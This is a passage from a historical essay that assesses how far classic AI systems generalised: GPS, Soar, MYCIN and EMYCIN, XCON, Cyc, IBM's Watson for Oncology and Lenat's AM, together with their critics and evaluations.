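Newell claimed less for GPS than its name suggests. He wrote in his 1963 guide that the name expressed an "aspiration" that GPS should handle a wide range of tasks, and also the fact that its organization was independent of the task "in many respects". Ernst and Newell called their 1969 book on the program *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. A case study can succeed even if it reports, as theirs did, that generality had serious drawbacks. I think this answers the charge that they misled their readers, but most people who heard of the General Problem Solver never read the book. McDermott himself conceded in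 the end that most AI workers knew the pitfalls of a difficult field and did good work anyway.

### Lighthill on combinatorial explosion

A more consequential attack came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, whom Britain's Science Research Council asked to survey the field. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. He argued that one general cause of the field's disappointments was researchers' failure to recognize the implications of the "combinatorial explosion".

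Suppose ten operators apply in every state. A computer can easily check all 100,000 possible sequences of five steps. But there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps, and checking a million per second would take about three million years. A method that does well on short puzzles may therefore be impractical for problems only a few times longer, and faster computers help very little.

Lighthill also argued that general techniques had failed by their own standard, because programs that solved abstract problems, such as rearranging blocks on an imaginary table, worked "when and only when" their programmers had put in a substantial quantity of human knowledge about the domain. He counted heuristics as such knowledge. For example, a program searching for a path through a network needed a person's estimate of how close each point was to the goal.

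John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is usually defined as a device for reducing it. He was right. If a heuristic cuts the ten operators in the example to two, only about a million twenty-step sequences remain, and the same computer can get through them in a second. Means-ends analysis was a heuristic of this kind.

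But people had to supply the heuristic in GPS, since its differences and table of connections were human knowledge about each task. Lighthill's second argument therefore fits GPS much better than his first does. McCarthy replied to the second argument that Lighthill had missed how hard it is to represent knowledge in a program at all, which was a central research problem. That reply is a good defense of AI research, but it does little to support any claim that GPS was already general.

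McCarthy wrote that every now and then somebody invents a scheme that is supposed to solve any problem once it has the specific knowledge that a human has, and he gave GPS as an example. The inventors had published predictions based on such schemes, and "regrettably they were mistaken". He thought one of these schemes would probably prove adequate eventually, but asked their inventors to express their hopes more guardedly in the meantime. His last example was "perhaps the current Carnegie-Mellon production formalism", which was Newell's next project.

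### From GPS to Soar

A production is an if-then rule that applies itself whenever its conditions hold. Newell and Simon became interested in productions because of weaknesses in GPS. People solving arithmetic puzzles often acted on small pieces of knowledge about the current situation, without comparing it to the goal. GPS also had a tendency to pursue one subgoal after another into a deeper and deeper hole, because its subroutines had no access to the wider context. With productions, a relevant piece of knowledge could take effect at any moment. (Newell's lectures on the subject at Stanford in 1967 gave Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum the idea of using such rules for specialist knowledge in DENDRAL, the first expert system.)

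In the early 1980s Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom combined productions with the states and operators of GPS in Soar, originally short for "state, operator and result". GPS had used means-ends analysis on every problem. Means-ends analysis is one of several "weak methods", strategies that need little knowledge of the task and so can be used almost anywhere. Another is hill climbing, in which a program always takes the step that improves its position most. Newell and Laird wanted a universal weak method, so that nobody would have to choose a strategy for each task. The program would use its knowledge of the task to behave as if it had chosen the right one.

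Soar also addressed the trade-off between power and generality with a general method that could build up fast, specialized knowledge through use. When its rules didn't determine what to do next, it automatically set a subgoal and searched for a solution. It then stored the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that it could skip the search the next time.

The team tested this by rebuilding part of a practical program, R1, in Soar. R1 was an expert system that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Its creator, John McDermott (not the critic), had been teasing his former colleagues about real tasks. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, the result showed that Soar could start with general knowledge that took a lot of computation to use and compile it into efficient rules. They were describing their own system, and the team had copied only part of a program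 whose solution was already known. But it was a harder test than the puzzles, because the problem had mattered to a company before AI researchers worked on it.

Soar's three builders made it the center of their research from 1983, and Newell worked on it until he died in 1992. As with GPS, people still had to fill the general framework with knowledge about each task.

### What survived in planning and psychology

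Means-ends analysis became a standard part of automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions to reach a goal. Laird and Rosenbloom name STRIPS (1971) as the classic example. Each STRIPS action has a list of conditions that must hold beforehand and a list of facts it makes true or false. A planner can therefore select an action for its effects and treat any unmet conditions as subgoals, as when the traveler chooses a flight and then needs a ticket.

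The idea of making a rough plan before filling in the details also lasted. Newell and Simon's subjects sometimes did this. An extended version of GPS, called Planning GPS, solved a simplified problem first and used the solution as a guide to the full one. ABSTRIPS, a 1974 planner, took a similar approach. Neither program could switch between the rough plan and the details as freely as people did.

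Planning researchers also ran into a basic flaw called the Sussman anomaly, which C2 Wiki lists among the reasons GPS was less general than it looks. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that works on "A on B" first will move C to the table and put A on B, but then it has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, which buries A under two blocks. Each subgoal is easy, but a program that finishes one before it considers the other will undo its own work. The solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

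GPS did worse as a theory of human thinking. Ohlsson, who had trained in Newell and Simon's methods, concluded in *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012) that their search for one strategy behind all problem solving had failed. People often use other strategies, such as reasoning by analogy or working forward. In 1974, the psychologist James Greeno found that people solve missionaries and cannibals, one of GPS's showpiece tasks, in short bursts of correct forward moves, without the stack of subgoals that GPS built up to solve it.

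Ohlsson's second objection, which matters just as much for AI, is that GPS needed a table linking differences to operators, and people had to write a new one for every type of task. A psychologist can't say that a person learned the table from experience, because the theory was meant to explain how people solve unfamiliar problems.

According to Ohlsson, the theory of heuristic search is what remains in psychology. In this theory, people solve unfamiliar problems by trying actions in their heads, judging the results and backing up when they don't like them. He calls it the centerpiece of current understanding but also "seriously incomplete", since it doesn't explain where people get the states and operators they search through. Newell and Simon themselves suggested in the early 1970s that the field should work on this.

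Search remained in use in AI too, even after many researchers had turned to specialist knowledge. Newell observed in his 1983 history that heuristic search kept appearing in expert systems, except where the problems were extremely easy compared with the knowledge people had put in. So the general part of GPS was the idea of guided search through states, which is much broader than the program itself.

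### How much ten solutions prove

The ten solutions prove that one program could work on river crossings, integrals and sentences, once people had described them suitably. This was not obvious in 1957, and a list of solved problems is enough to demonstrate it.

The list is much weaker evidence that means-ends analysis is a powerful method, because five of the tasks are tiny. Missionaries and cannibals has only 32 arrangements of the people and the boat, 20 of them safe. Father and sons has 16 arrangements and the three coins have 8. The two jugs can hold 54 combinations of whole gallons, and the Tower of Hanoi has only 81 positions even with four disks. A program that blindly tried every move and recorded the positions it had reached would solve all five.

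Limited memory was a practical reason to keep the problems small. In the 1963 version, each goal took up 100 to 150 words of memory and there were fewer than 16,000 words of working space, so the computer's main memory could hold at most 160 goals. Ernst and Newell could not have tested the program on a problem as large as a real planning problem. This explains why there is no evidence from problems of that size, but it doesn't show that the program could have solved them.

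McCarthy complained about what he called "look ma, no hands" AI papers, which report that a computer did something new without identifying the mechanism responsible. Ernst and Newell avoided this. They published the lost logic problems, the lucky water jug solution and the kinds of task they had left out, which reveal more about the limits of GPS than another solved puzzle would have. The obvious next test was to let outsiders choose the problems and have the program work out its own states, operators and differences. GPS could not be tested this way because it could not turn an ordinary description of a problem into the form it needed.

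## One system rebuilt for new fields: expert systems and Watson

The builders of expert systems gave up on running one program unchanged on every problem and rebuilt it for each field. If Feigenbaum was right that knowledge matters much more than the inference method, a simple method should reach an expert's level with enough knowledge, and it should work in another field when given that field's knowledge instead. Stanford University's MYCIN project, which began with a program that advised doctors on infections, tested both predictions.

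### Working backward from a diagnosis

MYCIN used backward chaining. It started from a question, such as which organism is causing an infection, and looked up the rules whose conclusions could help answer it. It then checked whether each rule's conditions were met. If other rules could settle a condition, it treated that condition as a new question and repeated the process. If no rule could, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

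Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, print a rule from CLOT, a program that used the same machinery to diagnose bleeding disorders. Suppose that a patient came in because of a history of bleeding, has had a significant bleed and has a defect in the clotting enzymes. Suppose also that the defect lies in what doctors call the intrinsic pathway and that nothing else is interfering with clotting. The rule then concludes that the patient definitely has hemophilia A or one of a few related conditions. A consultation can use it roughly like this:

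1. The program wants a diagnosis. This rule would supply one, so the program takes up its conditions.
2. To judge whether the bleed was significant, it asks what kind of bleed it was, whether it started at once or after a delay, and whether bleeding disorders run in the family.
3. To find out whether the clotting enzymes are defective, it asks for the results of standard blood tests.
4. To locate the defect, it uses the same test results, so it has no new questions.
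5. To rule out interference, it asks about recent exercise, drugs and chronic illness.

The patient in the sample consultation is a 90-year-old woman with bleeding into a joint. CLOT concludes with a certainty of 0.97 that she has a clotting defect. It also gives the hemophilia group a certainty of 0.97, although the rule for that conclusion is labeled "definite". The program calculates this figure by multiplying the rule's own certainty (1.0) by that of its least certain condition (0.97).

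When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties x and y, the combined certainty is x + y(1 − x). MYCIN ignored any conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 or less, mostly to avoid wasting the doctor's time on weak leads. Two rules worth 0.1 each combine to 0.19, so they weren't enough to put an organism on its list. The formula works badly when many rules apply at once. Twenty-one rules worth 0.2 each push a conclusion past 0.99, so with enough weak evidence every hypothesis looks nearly certain.

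*Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, concedes that the team's attempt to justify these numbers by probability theory was flawed. The numbers combined how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. This did little harm in MYCIN, because a doctor facing a severe infection treats several likely causes at once and doesn't need to know their exact order. But it built an assumption about medicine into the supposedly general part of the program.

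MYCIN had about 450 rules, another 1,000 or so facts in tables, and a list of 120 organisms. In the last of three evaluations, experts from outside Stanford rated treatment recommendations from MYCIN and from Stanford's faculty, junior doctors and students for a random selection of hard cases. The raters disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's infectious disease specialists. Buchanan and Shortliffe found it "somewhat surprising" that a simple, well-known method could perform so well. The result is good evidence for the first half of Feigenbaum's argument, at least in one field.

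### Taking the medicine out

In the fall of 1974, Bill van Melle tested the MYCIN team's claim that the program's medical knowledge was separate from its reasoning. Using the service manual for a 1975 Pontiac, he wrote fifteen rules for diagnosing a car horn that didn't work. Under one rule, the mechanic replaces the relay if the horn is dead, the relay clicks when someone presses the button, and a test lamp fails to light. The rules used very little of MYCIN's machinery because none of them involved uncertainty. The program ran, but the exercise exposed places where the programmers had cheated, such as using the word "organism" to mean "cause" in supposedly general code.

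The team then built EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", which was MYCIN without its knowledge of infections. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, another chapter of the same book, EMYCIN kept the form of MYCIN's rules and its basic inference mechanism. Most of the new work went into tools for people adding knowledge to the program, such as a shorthand for typing in rules and checks for duplicate rules.

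A toy example in the EMYCIN manual shows the division of labor between the program and the rules its user writes. The user creates a business adviser with a single rule, which recommends a large computer to any company that has a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees. The program recommends one to IBM. When the user describes Stanford's inventory problem, the program reports that it can't reach a conclusion, because nobody has written a rule about inventory.

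The same reasoning program went into systems about lungs, airplane wings and blood.

| System | What it advises on | Rules | How people built it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUFF | Diagnosing lung disease | 55 | Engineers replaced MYCIN's rules about infections; it later took readings directly from instruments |
| SACON | Choosing a method for simulating how a structure behaves under stress | 170 | About two months of an expert's time, and as much again to enter and test the rules |
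| CLOT | Diagnosing bleeding disorders | 63 | Three days with a third-year medical student |

SACON was the furthest from medicine. Engineers used the MARC program to simulate things like metal fatigue in an aircraft wing, but needed about a year of experience to learn all its options. SACON asked about the structure and its loads, then recommended one or more of 36 classes of analysis. In a demonstration on the wing of a Boeing 747, it asked 26 questions and gave nine pieces of advice on setting up the simulation. Bennett and Engelmore found that EMYCIN's medical origins caused problems in only a few places, mostly in the wording of its questions and advice.

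CLOT is much weaker evidence. It could distinguish 13 diagnoses, but no expert physician had refined its rules. Bennett and Engelmore guessed that an expert could now fill in the details quickly, but said they hadn't had a chance to test this. They also report no trial of SACON against experienced engineers. So people could express knowledge from other fields in EMYCIN's rules with fairly little work (about four hours per rule for SACON and one for CLOT), but neither system was shown to give advice as good as an expert's.

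### The kind of problem that fits

The four fields sound unrelated, but the programs all did the same kind of job. They took a fixed set of facts about one case and picked conclusions from a list that somebody had written in advance. *Major Lessons from This Work* says this openly. Whether EMYCIN helps depends more on how closely a problem resembles diagnosis than on what the subject is. Buchanan and Shortliffe give these conditions for a suitable problem:

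- The answer comes from a predefined list of hypotheses that explain the data.
- The data are a snapshot, so nobody has to keep revising the answer as new readings arrive.
- Practitioners often need a textbook or an expert to solve it.
- Experts need some time to reason about it, but not dozens of hours.
- The subject is narrow enough for people to write down the knowledge in a reasonable time.
- A limited vocabulary can describe every case.

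The list in the first condition let MYCIN weigh the evidence for each of 120 organisms separately, so it never had to compare the more than three billion possible combinations of six.

Choosing drugs is different, because whether to give one drug depends on which others the patient is getting. The team could not easily express this in MYCIN's rules, so they wrote a specialized procedure for it. Even the original program therefore needed a second method to recommend treatment, which was half of its job.

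The team also abandoned EMYCIN's framework in two other medical programs, VM and ONCOCIN. VM monitored patients on breathing machines, so its data kept changing. ONCOCIN helped doctors manage chemotherapy, which required the program to carry out steps in a strict order. Adapting EMYCIN to such tasks would have meant rethinking every part of it. This technical failure shows that EMYCIN's limits depended on the kind of task. It could move from problems about blood to problems about aircraft wings more easily than from diagnosing an infection to choosing the drugs for it.

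MYCIN's knowledge was also less reusable than its builders expected. They built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on its rules, assuming that rules good enough for diagnosing patients would be good enough for teaching students. But a rule that links a symptom directly to a disease leaves out the chain of causes in between, which students need even though specialists don't.

Buchanan and Shortliffe compared EMYCIN with earlier attempts at a general problem solver and wrote that its generality was "intended to be strongly bounded". The evidence fits that claim well. EMYCIN's successes with lungs, structures, blood and car horns all involved a form of diagnosis, so they are weak evidence that it would work in a fifth field where the task was different.

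### A program that doctors didn't use

Despite its good ratings, MYCIN never went into use on a hospital ward, and the team stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978. In a typical consultation, the doctor had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, even when the information was already on another computer in the same building. Doctors couldn't volunteer information before the program asked for it. Many would rather have phoned a specialist. The program also needed a type of computer that hospitals didn't have, and it covered too few kinds of infection to be worth the trouble.

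The last of these is a gap in MYCIN's knowledge, and the rest are problems of cost and convenience. Buchanan and Shortliffe admitted in retrospect that they had been naive to believe in the "better mousetrap" theory, in which the world adopts any program that performs well on an important problem. They still thought it right to test a program's advice separately from its usefulness, since a program that gives bad advice isn't worth adopting, however convenient it is.

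### Commercial systems five years later

Companies built many expert systems in the 1980s, but published reports tend to cover the successful ones. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use and reported that some had cut tasks from days to minutes. The survey could only include systems that somebody had chosen to write about, and people rarely write up a system their company has dropped.

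Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a 1987 catalog of commercial systems to track down a large group of them by telephone and ask what had become of each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill attributed the short lives of many systems mainly to users who didn't accept them, developers who left, trouble in moving from development to maintenance, and changes in company priorities, not to failures to meet technical or economic goals. A system that solved its problem but was abandoned when its programmer resigned therefore still counts as a technical success when judging whether the technique worked across fields.

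The catalog listed systems initially reported as successes, though, so Gill's sample provides little evidence about projects that failed before anyone could list them. Former developers and managers may also prefer to blame organizational problems rather than admit that the program wasn't very good. A survival rate of a third over five years is hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary business software of the same period.

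In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (2002), Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen give more detail on a smaller group, eight systems that Nokia's research center developed between 1986 and 1990. They had worked on these systems. Five of the eight show how much the causes of decline could vary.

| System | Task | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Nokia used it for several hundred deliveries, then dropped it when its fixed-line business shrank |
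| CabCon | Designing cables | It stayed mostly experimental, because its rules couldn't produce a wide enough range of designs |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | The automatic design rules proved too rigid and hard to maintain, but its graphical interface survived |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Users preferred to arrange tasks by hand, and the tool lived on as a visual planner |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | A bank used it, but its few thousand rules were hard to check and maintain |

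CabCon failed technically, and DXCON lost its market. RFT and Nokia Planner lasted for years, but largely because people liked drawing and moving things on a screen. Counting them as surviving expert systems would give the reasoning method too much credit.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

XCON, the most famous commercial expert system, was originally called R1. Customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) could choose from so many components that some orders contained parts that didn't work together and others lacked something essential. Human editors had to catch these mistakes, which held up production, and DEC had tried many times to automate the job and failed. XCON succeeded, and by about 1984 it was configuring all the VAX-11 computers DEC made in the United States.

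XCON had to construct a layout of components in a cabinet, and EMYCIN handled construction tasks badly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON in a different rule language, OPS4. Its success therefore supports the broad idea of putting expertise into rules, but not the idea of one reusable reasoning program.

XCON was also never finished. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, the company set up a maintenance group after Carnegie Mellon delivered about 750 rules in 1980. Most of the group's members were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none knew OPS4. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

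The program had 2,500 rules by the time Polit wrote, and it kept growing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put it at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

Early expert systems had largely avoided this upkeep problem. Bobrow and colleagues wrote that the direct style of programming behind systems such as DENDRAL suited small bodies of knowledge that didn't change often. DEC's product line was large and changed all the time. Upkeep was partly an organizational burden and partly a technical one, because thousands of interacting rules are hard to edit safely. Gill's distinction between technical and managerial reasons is therefore less sharp than it sounds.

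DEC also built XSEL, a program related to XCON, to help sales staff put together orders. The people maintaining XCON had no time to look after it, so the company had to train more employees. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. DEC had mostly carried over a skill from one system to the next, much as Feigenbaum had expected of knowledge engineering, and that skill was expensive to teach.

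### Cyc and common sense

Expert systems could also fail badly on cases their builders hadn't imagined. John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, came from a male patient, and the program accepted this. Buchanan and Shortliffe say he did it maliciously. The toy business adviser accepted that IBM had ten million employees. MYCIN did contain a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, but no one can write down every such fact for every new system.

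In 1984, Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write down common-sense knowledge for other systems to use. Lenat argued that expert systems were brittle, meaning that they failed abruptly outside their specialty, because they had no common sense. A person who knows nothing about medicine, for example, still knows that men don't get pregnant. If later systems could share this sort of knowledge, moving to a new field would take much less work. Feigenbaum joined Lenat in arguing for this plan.

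Lenat's staff entered facts and rules by hand in a formal logical language for decades, continuing at a company called Cycorp from the mid-1990s. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn most of the rest by reading, but it learned far less this way than he had hoped. Cyc grew to millions of statements and found some paying customers, but their applications still needed their own specialist knowledge and programming, and Cyc never became the shared foundation for expert systems.

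Lenat's forecast clearly failed. That is weaker evidence against his diagnosis, since expert systems did lack common sense. Supporters could always reply that Cyc didn't yet contain enough of it, and nobody could say in advance how much would be enough. But Cyc was meant to save work in every later field, so it has to be judged by the work it saved, and after several decades of data entry there was little sign that it had saved work across fields.

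### Watson from quiz show to cancer ward

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where it searched a large store of text to answer questions on almost any subject. IBM then sold products under the same name in banking, manufacturing and, most prominently, medicine. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news outlet STAT published in Scientific American, describes IBM's promise that Watson for Oncology would sift through huge amounts of data and, as one IBM sales representative put it, identify "even new approaches" to treating cancer.

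Watson's treatment recommendations came from doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They trained the software on the treatments they preferred, not on how patients fared. On the quiz show Watson had found the answers itself, but here it searched published studies only to supply background reading for a recommendation that this training had already determined.

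STAT's reporters watched a session on bladder cancer in which three cancer specialists worked with five IBM engineers. The specialists decided, for one type of patient after another, which treatments Watson should mark green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). They had very little evidence about patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, but they had to choose a color anyway. This is knowledge engineering, as Feigenbaum had practiced it forty years earlier. IBM used the Watson name for its cancer product, but most of the ability that had won the quiz did not carry over.

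Nearly all the public research on Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with a hospital's doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea that compared Watson's recommendations with the treatments panels of specialists had chosen for the same patients. Seven of the studies gave a full breakdown, covering 1,738 cases.

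| Watson's rating of the treatment the panel chose | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended | 959 | 55% |
| For consideration | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 10% |
| Not among Watson's options | 110 | 6% |

Watson thus agreed with the panels in 84% of cases if "for consideration" counts as agreement, and in 55% if it doesn't. By the looser standard, the rate was 91% for stage I to III breast cancer but 42% for stage IV stomach cancer.

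Other choices could also raise the agreement figure. IBM announced 90% agreement in breast cancer at Manipal Hospitals in India, but Watson had matched only 73% of the decisions that Manipal's doctors made when they first treated the patients. The figure rose to 90% after the doctors reviewed their old cases in light of newer science. The review was reasonable, because Watson was using the newer science too, but it makes 90% a poor guide to how often the software would match doctors' everyday decisions.

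Agreement is a weak test in any case. If Watson and a panel agree, both may be wrong, and if they disagree, Watson may be right. A study also needs to know how often two panels of specialists would agree with each other. The MYCIN team had handled this better in the 1970s by asking outside experts to rate the program's advice alongside that of human doctors. STAT found no independent study of whether Watson for Oncology helped patients, and almost every study of agreement came from a paying customer, had IBM employees among its authors, or both. (Shortliffe himself, along with several IBM employees, was a co-author of Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, which looked at patients in Thailand.)

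A comparison with simpler software would have helped as well. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists results for several other programs that advise cancer specialists. One of them, the Lung Cancer Assistant, applied treatment guidelines as rules and matched the recorded treatment exactly in 57% of cases and at least partly in 79%. The patients and the definition of agreement were different, so we can't use these results to rank the two systems, but they give no reason to think Watson's advice was better than what ordinary rules could produce.

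Watson's advice also often didn't suit hospitals in other countries. In an unpublished Danish study, it agreed with the doctors only about 33% of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that disagreements arose mainly for economic reasons in China and often because of regional guidelines in Thailand. A treatment that is right for an insured patient in New York may be unaffordable elsewhere. One of the New York doctors called their influence on the software "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it on the grounds that they had seen thousands of patients. That experience is a fair reason to offer the advice as a second opinion from New York, but IBM was selling it to hospitals around the world.

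Some of Watson's advice was also erroneous and unsafe. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* summarizes a later STAT report on internal IBM documents. According to the documents, the errors came largely from Watson's training, which had used a small number of invented patients and the opinions of a few specialists for each type of cancer.

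Watson was as hard to maintain as XCON had been. After nearly six years, engineers and doctors had trained it on just seven types of cancer. The lead trainer, Mark Kris, said the guidelines for treating metastatic lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within a week, and Watson couldn't change that fast. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, and those that hadn't linked Watson to their records also had to type in the data, as MYCIN's users once did. A nurse at a Florida hospital spent about 90 minutes a week on this. In one case STAT observed there, Watson recommended a chemotherapy the doctors had already picked.

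IBM's other large cancer project, an adviser that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried to build with Watson, was never used to treat patients. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes a University of Texas audit, which found that the system was not in clinical use when IBM ended its support in September 2016. MD Anderson had paid IBM $39 million and the consulting firm PwC $23 million. Goldberg and Ong report in *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* that the hospital had also skirted the university's purchasing rules.

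An IBM executive correctly told BioWorld's *Watson Health uses ASCO as springboard in oncology sector* that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology", and overspending alone does not show whether Watson could advise on cancer. But Lynda Chin, who had led the project, also described technical obstacles. Watson had great trouble reading medical records because of their abbreviations, errors and different writing styles. There was also too little data to discover which patients respond to which treatment, since even 10,000 lung cancer patients become a small number once researchers divide them into subgroups. Quiz questions, by contrast, are short, are written for a stranger to understand, and have a known answer.

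In January 2022, IBM announced it was selling healthcare data and analytics assets from its Watson Health unit to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. AIwire (2022) reported that the unit brought in about $1 billion a year but had not made a profit. The sale included databases of insurance claims and drug information as well as software for medical images, so the unit's losses can't all be attributed to the cancer adviser.

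## Successes taken apart: AM, Eurisko and TD-Gammon

A program can succeed for reasons its author has not understood. AM, Eurisko and TD-Gammon all produced impressive results, which their critics mostly accepted. But later analysis changed the explanation of each success, and therefore which other fields the technique seemed likely to work in.

### How AM reached prime numbers

AM was Lenat's thesis program at Stanford, finished in 1976. It was built to define new mathematical concepts, collect examples of them and propose conjectures, but it could not prove anything. Lenat (1980) says in *The Nature of Heuristics* that it started with a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics. Each concept had a record with about twenty slots for its definition, examples, generalizations and so on.

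AM worked from an agenda of small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. A heuristic that proposed a task had to attach a reason for it, and AM combined each task's reasons into a rating. AM picked the highest-rated task and ran the heuristics that applied to it. These heuristics could fill in a slot, define a new concept or add more tasks to the agenda. Other heuristics rated the concepts. For instance, they rated an operation as more interesting if its results were the same kind of thing as its inputs.

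Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, prints part of a run in which AM arrived at prime numbers:

1. AM had recently defined the divisors of a number, so it collected examples. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6.
2. A heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases, in this case numbers with very few divisors. No number had zero divisors and only the number 1 had one. AM found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three.
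3. All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, such as 49. AM had not expected this, so it put their square roots on the agenda.
4. The square roots all seemed to have exactly two divisors. AM raised the ratings of both concepts.

The user then typed in a new name for "Numbers-with-2-divisors", which was "Primes". (The pattern holds because the only divisors of the square of a prime p are 1, p and p².)

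Within a couple of hours AM had defined about three hundred concepts, and mathematicians already knew about half of them. It conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). Lenat concluded that a few hundred general heuristics were enough to guide a mathematical researcher.

He did test one part of this. AM ran at half the speed when it alternated between its top-rated task and a random one. We would expect this slowdown if the random tasks were a waste of time, so it fits the idea that the ratings mattered. A run with only random tasks would have been a much better test.

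### From equal lists to numbers

AM's definitions were short pieces of Lisp, a programming language built around lists. Here is a Lisp-style definition of what it means for two lists to be equal, with the names put into plain English:

```
(SAME x y) =
  (OR (AND (EMPTY x) (EMPTY y))
      (AND (NOT (EMPTY x)) (NOT (EMPTY y))
           (EQUAL (FIRST x) (FIRST y))
           (SAME (REST x) (REST y))))
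```

Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if neither is empty, their first items are equal and the rest of one list is equal to the rest of the other. In a program that applies this definition, deleting the line that compares the first items turns the test for equality into a test for equal length. The program still steps through both lists together but no longer compares their items, so it accepts (A B) and (C D), and rejects (A B) and (C) because one list runs out first.

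AM made a change of this kind because one of its heuristics was to generalize concepts with few examples, and it had found very few equal pairs when it compared objects at random. It then used another heuristic, CANONIZE, to look for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal. It replaced every item with the symbol T, so any list of three things became (T T T). Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Joining two of them is equivalent to addition, since (T T) joined to (T T T) gives five Ts.

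Most programs don't respond to editing like this. Deleting a random line from a payroll program, for example, usually breaks it.

### Four explanations of AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study in bad method. They granted that its performance was impressive but found its techniques obscure. It was hard to tell from Lenat's thesis how AM stored and ran some of its rules. Some of the printed rules began with conditions such as "after trying to", which a program can check only if it keeps a record of what it has tried, as AM did. The thesis listed 243 rules, but the code had only about 150, some of them very large, because Lenat had often written several cooperating rules as one piece. A simple control loop deserves less credit for a discovery if much of the work happened inside a large rule that outsiders couldn't read.

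Lenat had written that it would not be fair to give AM heuristics that could guide it in only one situation. But AM's most important step, from lists to numbers, depended on CANONIZE, a heuristic that was general in form but that AM used exactly once, according to Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987). CANONIZE recognized only a few simple ways of altering a list, and its output had too little structure for it to work on again. The step also depended on Lenat, who connected lists of Ts with the idea of number when he named the result.

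Lenat first attributed AM's success to its heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1983) instead attributed it to the closeness of Lisp to mathematics. Many useful mathematical concepts have very short definitions in Lisp, so a program that makes small changes to short definitions will keep finding other useful concepts. Lenat wrote the same year that, seen this way, it looked "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

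This explanation also accounts for AM's decline. As AM built concepts out of other concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them were no longer likely to produce a meaningful concept. AM began to waste time on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. When Lenat added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM found some sensible ones, including parallel lines and similar triangles, but soon got stuck in the same way.

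Haase had rebuilt AM in an early version of his own discovery program, Cyrano, and reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), an earlier paper with the same main title, he called Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. Multiplication was one small change away from AM's starting definitions and divisors were five changes away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He thought AM deserved credit for turning its discoveries, such as numbers and primes, into new concepts from which it could search further.

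Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, went further and doubted that either the heuristics or the Lisp definitions explained AM's success. He suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts produced so many interesting ones that almost any search would have found them. He also thought that AM very rarely altered the Lisp code inside a definition, in which case Lisp's closeness to mathematics could explain little. Some evidence came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, who had applied a set of such operators by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more without touching the internal definitions.

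Shen's result shows that AM's guidance wasn't needed for a good part of elementary arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about what AM did, since Shen designed his own operators. Brute force also soon takes a lot of computation. Combining a hundred concepts in pairs gives 10,000 candidates, and combining those in pairs gives 100 million.

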